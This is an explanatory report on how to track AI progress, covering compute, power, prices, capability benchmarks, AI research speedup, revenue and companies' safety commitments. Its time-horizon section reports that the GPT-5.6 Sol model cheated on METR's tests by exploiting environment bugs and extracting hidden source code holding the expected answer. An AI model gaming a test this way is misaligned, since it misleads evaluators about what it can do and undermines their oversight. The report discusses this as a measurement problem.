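Power figures for the same computers can differ by a factor of two or more, depending on how much of the site they include. The 100,000 chips in the invented training run would draw 70 megawatts if each used 700 watts, the maximum rating of a standard H100. But the servers that hold them also contain processors, memory and network equipment. Nvidia's eight-chip server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, which brings the total to nearly 130 megawatts. This total is roughly the IT power, meaning the power that the computing hardware needs. Cooling and electrical losses add more, so the whole site might need 150 to 180 megawatts.

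Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks data centers by IT power. As of November 2026, the largest is Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers search company announcements, news and social media to find the sites, then study satellite images and any available permits. Where they know the number and type of chips, they multiply the number of chips by the server power drawn per chip. Otherwise they may have to infer the power from visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable.

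About 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle that gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so its lead over Colossus 2 is well within the error. To convert IT power to whole-site power, Epoch AI multiplies it by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and by 1.4 for most others, unless it has better evidence for a particular site. With those multipliers, the order would reverse, with New Carlisle needing about 1,240 megawatts and Colossus 2 about 1,320. Colossus 2 also leads in computing capacity. A row on "the largest data centre" therefore needs to name the measure, and a row that tracks the size of the largest site is safer than one that tracks which site is largest.

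All these figures are for capacity that the sites can already use, and planned capacity is much larger. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, the largest planned total in the ranking. New Carlisle has about 54% of its planned 1,925 megawatts, and Colossus 2 has about 62% of its planned 1,531. On a scorecard, only operating capacity belongs under current reading, while projected capacity fits in the target field.

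The ranking includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Company announcements don't have to meet that standard, and a company can announce new capacity before it has the chips, permits or electricity. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's Stargate programme had reached about seven gigawatts of planned capacity, towards a target of ten.

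Requests to connect to the grid are weaker evidence still. A developer that wants one data centre may apply to several utilities to see which can serve it soonest, so adding up the requests counts the same project more than once. The requests are a useful early sign of demand or of a queue, but a scorecard shouldn't add them to operating capacity.

Power also differs from electricity use. A site that draws one gigawatt for a whole year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, but most sites don't run at full capacity all the time. The usual source for world totals is the International Energy Agency, which estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity. At full load, New Carlisle would use about 11 terawatt-hours a year, or 2.6% of the data-centre total. The agency's figure covers every kind of data centre, including those that store email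 or stream films, so AI's electricity use could double and raise the total only modestly. The total is therefore a good measure of the strain on power supplies, but it is slow to show growth in AI.

### Capital spending

Capital spending is what a company spends on assets it will use for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Listed companies report it every quarter, so it is one of the few inputs that can eventually be taken from audited accounts. Combined capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose 84%, from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz.

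For 2026, Quartz projected $600 billion to $700 billion, based on the companies' guidance. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), from April, put the figure at nearly $700 billion for the large cloud companies. These are spring plans, which companies revise during the year. A scorecard that put $700 billion next to the $413 billion for 2025 would show growth of 69%, part of which hadn't happened yet. It would be better to enter the plan as a target until the companies publish their accounts. The resolution rule should also name the companies and specify whether leased equipment counts and whether "2026" means the calendar year, since Microsoft's financial year ends in June.

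The totals also cover more than AI. Axios notes that some of the money goes on data-centre leases and power contracts for future capacity, and on upkeep of existing systems. Amazon's total also includes spending on warehouses. The broadest figures are higher, with Epoch AI describing AI capital spending as already approaching $1 trillion a year.

The developers' own compute spending is a separate quantity, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is an annualised rate of nearly $40 billion. The annualised figure is one quarter's spending multiplied by four, so it overstates what Anthropic, whose spending is growing, actually spent over the past year. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute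 in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

Adding what an AI developer pays to rent compute to a cloud company's capital spending counts some of the same chips twice. For example, Amazon buys hardware, and Anthropic's payments to use it help Amazon recover the cost. A table can list both figures as long as nobody adds them together.

### Three kinds of price

Suppose the best available model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens on a task, so the task costs 20 cents. A year later, the best model costs only $4 per million tokens, but it reasons at greater length and uses 100,000 tokens, so the task costs 40 cents. By then, a small new model can match the first year's best. It costs 50 cents per million tokens and uses 40,000 tokens, so the task costs 2 cents.

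In one year in this invented market, the token price of the best model fell by 60%, the cost of a task on the best model doubled, and the cost of matching the previous year's performance fell by 90%. Published estimates for the real market differ at least as much.

| What the estimate measures | Source | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a given score | Epoch AI | To early 2025 | Falls 50-fold (median; range 9 to 900) |
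| Price of a given benchmark performance | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Price of running frontier models | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Rises 3- to 18-fold |
| Price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Falls 1.7-fold (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4) |
| Price per completed task, adjusted for capability | Zhu | April 2025 to July 2026 at the longest | Unclear, even in direction |

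For each of its price series, Epoch AI picked a benchmark score, listed each model that reached it at a new lowest price, and fitted a line to the logarithm of those prices. One series tracks GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It starts with GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and ends with Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, at $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices alone imply a 27-fold fall per year, but the fitted line gives 40-fold, so the resolution rule has to specify the calculation as well as the data.

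The median price decline across all the series rises from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when only data from 2024 onward are counted. However, the series stop in early 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These models use so many more tokens that their price per token would have been misleading. Excluding them was sensible for that dataset, but by late 2026 it would leave out many frontier models.

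Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, which allowed them to include reasoning models. They found that this price fell 5- to 10-fold a year on average, and attribute the slower rate to counting tokens, studying a later period and having many more models per benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified is much less certain because they had only 21 data points.

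Over the same period, the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because developers built larger models that reasoned for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk at the research organisation FAR.AI, explains how both trends can hold at once. Reasoning models do better when users spend more on them, so people pay more to get the best results, even as any fixed level of performance quickly becomes cheaper. The falling series shows whether AI is becoming affordable, while the rising one shows how much of the frontier's progress comes from extra compute. On GPQA Diamond, for example, scores improved only about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant.

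Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied the whole market, not just its cheapest models. He scored each model's capability from its benchmark results, estimated how list prices vary with capability, and calculated how the price of a constant level of capability changed from month to month. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. An index that followed each existing model's price fell by just 7% a year. Companies rarely cut those prices, and most of the improvement came from new models that were more capable at about the same price. Tracking the list price of one named model will therefore miss nearly all of the change.

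The index did not fall at a steady 40% pace. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. The result also depends on which benchmarks define capability. When Zhu left out six that showed signs consistent with contamination (models having seen the questions in training), the estimated fall was about 29% a year, with an interval that includes no fall. The ranking of models stayed nearly the same, but the estimated distances between them changed, and a price index depends on those distances.

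To estimate the price per completed task, Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tasks. Three versions of the index, which cover different months, give a rise of 36% a year, a rise of 120% and a fall of 38%. All the intervals include zero, so these data don't yet show whether the price is rising or falling. The main weakness is that the token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which he applied to every earlier month.

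Zhu's results don't refute faster estimates, though. He cites work by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, who estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. They looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget, and Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on their frontier.

The paper's revision history shows why a scorecard needs a change log. In the first version, the logarithm of the price per token fell by 0.73 a year, compared with 0.51 in the second. The first version's data for August 2026 came from live web pages, while earlier data came from archived pages, and this change of source looked like a drop in price. Zhu then ended the data window in July and withdrew the first version's per-task result.

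Current prices per task vary widely between models, even on the same set of tasks. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that work with data, used list prices from 6 October 2026. A basic run of GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task, while a basic run of the Chinese model GLM cost about 5 cents. Using several agents together multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models. These are costs per attempted task and don't adjust for the quality of the answers. A row that tracks the price of a task has to keep the tasks, the required quality and the set-up fixed, or the price can change 100-fold when somebody picks a different model.

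### Competition and technical progress

A list price includes the seller's profit margin, so it can fall because the technology got cheaper to run or because competition cut the margin. Epoch AI thought lower margins might explain some of the price falls it measured but found no clear evidence of this. If a price target on a scorecard is met because of a price war, that is weak evidence of rapid progress, since a price war could break out as easily on the slow path as on the fast one.

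One way to separate them is to look at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can offer the same model, so none can charge much more than it costs to serve. Gundlach and colleagues took the rate at which these models' prices fell and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a reduction of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data. They treated the gap between closed and open models as an estimate of the effect of competition. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* also finds that prices fell less, and more evenly, for open models than for closed ones, and suggests that cheap open models may have pushed down the prices of closed ones around May 2024.

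The method is imperfect because open and closed models may differ in technology as well as in profit margins, and a company may host an open model at a loss to attract customers. Prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to progress. Axios reported in April 2026 that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand despite record spending, and such a shortage lets sellers charge more for the same technology.

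A builder who wants a price row to track technical progress could restrict it to open-weight models, fix a benchmark score and count all the tokens a model uses to reach it. Restricting the row to open models would add some delay, since the best ones have tended to trail the frontier by a few months to a year.

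## Measuring capability and economic use

Measures of capability and economic use, like those of compute, power and prices, depend on choices that headlines often omit. For example, METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a score of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

### Time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon as a way to express AI ability in human terms. METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators fit a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the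 length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. The curve is easiest to read as odds:

odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^k

The exponent k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and k is 1. Its odds of success are 1 (50%) on a 10-hour task and 4 (80%) on a 2.5-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 2.5 hours. If k were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be only about 38 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

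A horizon of 10 hours refers to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish the same task several times faster. Adding up short tasks doesn't produce a long horizon, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The human times come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer or a new hire, so someone who already knows the project would often need much less time.

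Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes, and the best models now fail too few tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's estimate for it was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Long tasks are expensive to add because a skilled person must spend days on each one to establish its length.

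A second problem is cheating. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
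|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first and last values are more than four doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that's true. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three values robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

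*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new results that METR published in November 2026. The new suite adds longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, this is the milestone that a researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues guessed was about 20 months away. Astra came out about a year after those interviews. However, because the tasks changed, the new results are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

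Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support part of Witkin's critique in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that the original tasks are too unlike real work because a computer can score all of them, none involves working with others, and few penalize mistakes. He also considers METR's sample of human testers small and biased.

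METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and has found that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. The horizon's growth rate is therefore a better signpost than its length in hours, which doesn't measure how long a job an employer can hand over.

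### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index gets around the limits of any one test by combining many. It assumes that each model has a single capability value, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

A program then searches for the values that best reproduce all the published scores. Two models can be compared even if they weren't run on the same tests. If models A and B were both run on an easy test, and B and C were both run on a hard one, B links A to C. This lets the index span several years, even though older models would score zero on many current tests and newer models would get nearly everything right on the old tests. The index still needs a supply of benchmarks that the newest models haven't saturated.

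Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and it scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5. Differences in points mean more, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI has units of equal size. Anyone who says that progress has doubled in speed is assuming that a point near 160 represents as much improvement as a point near 130.

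The index is also closely related to the time horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the 80% horizon. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year, horizons would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's measured rate, so the two rows belong in one group. They also share a blind spot. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in its data was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers can train models on the results.

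AI companies now keep versions of the index that include models they haven't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version to estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

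Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. A row therefore has to specify whose models the index covers and whether the public can use them.

### Single benchmarks and test software

A single benchmark is easier to understand than an index, but it can stop being useful within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. A scorecard updated once a year could have missed most of the period in which the benchmark was useful.

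The two September scores differ because of the test software, also called a harness or scaffold. This program gives the model each task, passes on the model's actions, and manages what the model can remember of earlier steps. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's model. The 99.9% score came from the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory-management features that OpenAI designed.

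Both scores are legitimate. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, and the foundation treats its result as the like-for-like score. The other harness gives a better idea of what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's tools. But a target of 90% by the end of September would have been met with only one of the harnesses, so the resolution rule has to specify which one counts before the scores are known.

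Even two scores on the same leaderboard may not be comparable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI ran its model at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and compared it with Fable at its maximum setting. The OpenAI model's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. If those nine tasks, 7% of the test, were unusually easy or hard, they could account for much of the lead.

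### AI's contribution to AI research

Estimates of how much AI speeds up the people who build it range from almost nothing to twelvefold. METR's follow-up to its 2025 trial found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's staff surveys gave a figure of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. By October, users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

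A controlled trial compares working times with and without AI, so it doesn't depend on people's impressions. But METR thinks its trial underestimated how much time AI saves, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The trial also covered older tools than the later surveys did.

The surveys probably err in the other direction. AI company employees may overrate their own product, and anyone would struggle to estimate how long a task would have taken without a tool they use all day. METR called Anthropic's October polls very weak evidence because they were informal and staff put little effort into their answers.

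The growth in survey answers may still be informative. The figure rose from 1.25 to 4, so the part above 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. If staff exaggerated this part by the same factor both times, the doubling time is unaffected. But if they became more enthusiastic as the models improved, and so exaggerated more, the true growth was slower. Basing a row on the same question and the same group of people each time can reduce this problem but not remove it.

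Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up individuals wouldn't show how much it speeds up the company. Suppose AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at their own work, but half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run. A 100-day project would then take about 54 days, which is only 1.85 times as fast. Coding uplift, researcher productivity and the company's pace of progress therefore need separate rows.

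METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so other outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

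Companies' statements can be accurate and still mislead. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. People compiling a scorecard should ask for the estimate and its range, because "not yet by a factor of 2" could also describe a speedup of 1.1.

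The other kind of evidence is the share of work that AI does. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In September, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, a rating it made with its own models. The two shares can differ so much because the first measures code written, while the second measures responsibility for the work. Neither shows how much longer the work would have taken without AI.

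OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

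These rates allow a rough comparison with METR's horizons. If each rate applies to the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the odds formula gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The second figure is a long extrapolation from two points, but Naam also gets 16 minutes after adjusting OpenAI's data for unclear tasks and faulty tools. He gets nine minutes for Google. He calculates that horizons inferred from capability scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

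Part of this gap comes from METR's use of people who don't know the project, which Naam says could account for a factor of up to ten. The rest could reflect messier work or different definitions of success. Naam also argues that the workplace horizon is growing much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks. That evidence is weaker, because researchers tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, so success rates can rise slowly while capability grows quickly. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI warns of such changes in the mix of tasks, and that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The two estimates cover different periods, so the difference alone doesn't show that OpenAI's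 progress has sped up.

### Revenue and adoption

Revenue complements benchmarks because it reflects what customers pay for, but AI companies usually publicise their run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. If a company earns $1 billion in January and its monthly revenue grows by 10% a month, it earns $2.85 billion in December. Its run rate is then $34 billion, but its booked revenue for the year, which is what eventually appears in the accounts, is only $21 billion. The run rate is a more up-to-date signpost, but comparing it with the previous year's booked revenue exaggerates growth.

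Revenue figures also vary in reliability depending on their source. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025. In mid-August 2026, The Business Times reported a run rate of over $40 billion, and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. If both reports are right and measure the same thing, revenue grew by as much as 75% in under seven weeks. But one figure may have been out of date, or the two may cover different kinds of revenue. Scorecard keepers can list the $70 billion as a report, but they should wait for a company statement or published accounts before resolving a target. Anthropic's revenue should become easier to verify after its recent stock-market listing, since public companies have to publish accounts.

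Revenue is also an imperfect measure of capability because it depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company reserves for customers. A company that keeps its best model for internal research earns nothing from it directly, so revenue could lag behind capability just as research speeds up.

Adoption figures vary with the question and the firms that answer it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and other analyses of US Census data put the share of American firms using AI at 18%, and at 22% when the same question was asked eight months later. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Like flat productivity, that unchanged share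 can't show whether the gains are late or won't come, so adoption and its effects need separate rows.

### What each row must state

Every row needs a date, a source and the name of whoever ran the test or collected the data. The other details depend on the measure.

| Measure | What the row must also state | When to mark the reading as unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Success rate, task suite, agent software, interval, treatment of cheating | The value is above the suite's ceiling, or the treatment of cheating changes it several-fold |
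| Capability index | Whose version, which models, whether they are public, start of the trend | Different reasonable analyses disagree about whether growth sped up |
| Single benchmark | Test software, reasoning setting, number of tasks, version of the test | Scores are near the maximum, or models took different sets of tasks |
| Coding uplift | Trial or survey, who took part, which tools, individual or company-wide effect | The people who benefit most stayed out, or the question changed |
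| Share of research work | Unit (code, tasks or responsibility), who judged success | The mix of tasks changed |
| Revenue | Run rate or booked revenue, period, company statement or unnamed source | Reports differ and nobody has published accounts |
| Business adoption | Exact question, size and country of firms, whether large firms count for more | The survey changed its wording or sample |

A complete entry for GPT-5.6 Sol would give METR's June 2026 estimate of its time horizon at 50% success, which is 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40), and specify that METR used the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and ReAct agent software. This estimate counts cheating attempts as failures, so the entry would also give the estimates if they are discarded (71 hours) or counted as successes (over 270 hours). It would include two caveats. METR does not consider the result robust, and OpenAI had to approve the post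 before METR could publish it, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

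## Turning safety commitments into checkable signposts

A safety row that records only whether a developer has published a safety framework would show the same reading for frameworks that differ widely in quality. AI companies pledged to publish such frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the twelve published by then with risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic's framework scored 34% and Cohere's scored 8%.

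Such a row also can't get worse unless a company withdraws its framework altogether. In August 2025, xAI replaced the framework it had published in February. It changed "would" to "may" and dropped its promise that outsiders would test its safeguards, but the row would have stayed at "yes".

### Five questions about one commitment

A better row tracks a single commitment instead of a whole document. Its keeper asks five questions:

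1. Has the company published the commitment, in a dated text that anyone can read?
2. Does the text state a threshold and a consequence, in the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y"?
3. Has the company carried it out?
4. Has an outsider with no stake in the answer checked?
5. Has the company since weakened it?

Each question depends on the one before it, because nobody can tell whether a company has kept a promise that has no threshold, and an outsider can't confirm an action the company hasn't taken. A company can weaken a commitment at any time, so whoever maintains the signposts has to compare the current wording with the original at every update.

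Many commitments fail as signposts because they lack a clear threshold. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders can verify, how much risk they would accept, and vague words such as "severe" are common. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold as AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. An outsider could have tried to check that, but would struggle with a later version, which compared the acceleration with "historical rates" instead.

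Whether a company has carried out a commitment should be recorded as yes, no or not yet due. Stelling and colleagues give an example of "no": xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results). Outside checks are even rarer, and none of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

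### What became of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

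| Question | Answer for the pledge to pause |
|---|---|
| Published? | Yes, with earlier versions still available |
| Threshold and consequence? | Mostly. Reaching a capability threshold required stronger safeguards, or a pause without them, but a footnote allowed exceptions |
| Carried out? | In part. Anthropic activated the required safeguards for some models in May 2025, but reported several lapses in 2024 |
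| Checked by an outsider? | Only the procedure. The policy provided for a roughly annual outside review, which did not cover outcomes |
| Since weakened? | Yes, in February 2026 |

Anthropic described its 2024 lapses as small. One set of evaluations was three days late, and some evaluations didn't use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. In the next version of its policy, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. A scorecard should record both the late evaluations and the longer interval, because otherwise a company could improve its record just by relaxing its rules.

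Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the February rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop states from stealing its models became one of the industry-wide recommendations.

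Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change but came to see it more favourably, as they explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the footnote would have let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. They think it is better to admit such limits than to retain a commitment the company won't follow. But they expect that a report admitting unacceptable risk would cause less alarm than a pause, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to promise less.

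Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building highly capable models, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe and Anthropic can't yet do the same. The company concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions hold. A row tracking whether it delays development when required could therefore remain "not yet due" indefinitely.

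Other parts of the new policy are easier to check. Anthropic promised a public Risk Report every three to six months, covering its deployed models and some internal ones, and a public list of safety goals. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had met two of the goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. But Anthropic chooses the goals and judges its own progress, so no outsider checks these rows.

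Later versions strengthened some clauses and weakened others, so one label for the whole policy would hide these changes. From April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, could ask for outside review of a Risk Report and had to approve the reviewers. In February, Anthropic promised to share unredacted reports with all staff who held regular clearance. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised them to at least 200 employees, with a minimally redacted version for the other staff with regular clearance.

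Outside review is compulsory when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which now means one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A central part of that threshold is a doubling in the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, if normal progress multiplied effective computing power by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81, the equivalent of two normal years. Anthropic's August claim of a speedup "not yet by a factor of 2" therefore helps determine whether outside review is compulsory. METR's later estimate of about twofold doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the definition includes other conditions and the estimate was uncertain.

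The old row on the scorecard should end with the entry "withdrawn, 24 February 2026" and stay visible. The new promises need their own rows.

### Two ways of grading companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A panel of seven experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June and gave letter grades, which the institute converted to numbers from 4.3 (A+) to 0 (F). Each reviewer graded only the domains within their expertise and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

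Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded only the text of the frameworks. They scored each of 65 criteria at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, giving "may" a lower score than "will", and published a reason for every score. The criteria belong to four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The table compares their scores with those in the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, including *AI Safety Index* (2025).

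| Company | Index, winter 2025 | Index, summer 2026 | Change | Framework score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | 21% |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 | No framework |
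| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | No framework |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | – | No framework |

The other seven companies in the framework study are G42 (24%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), NVIDIA (16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median for all twelve is 18%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

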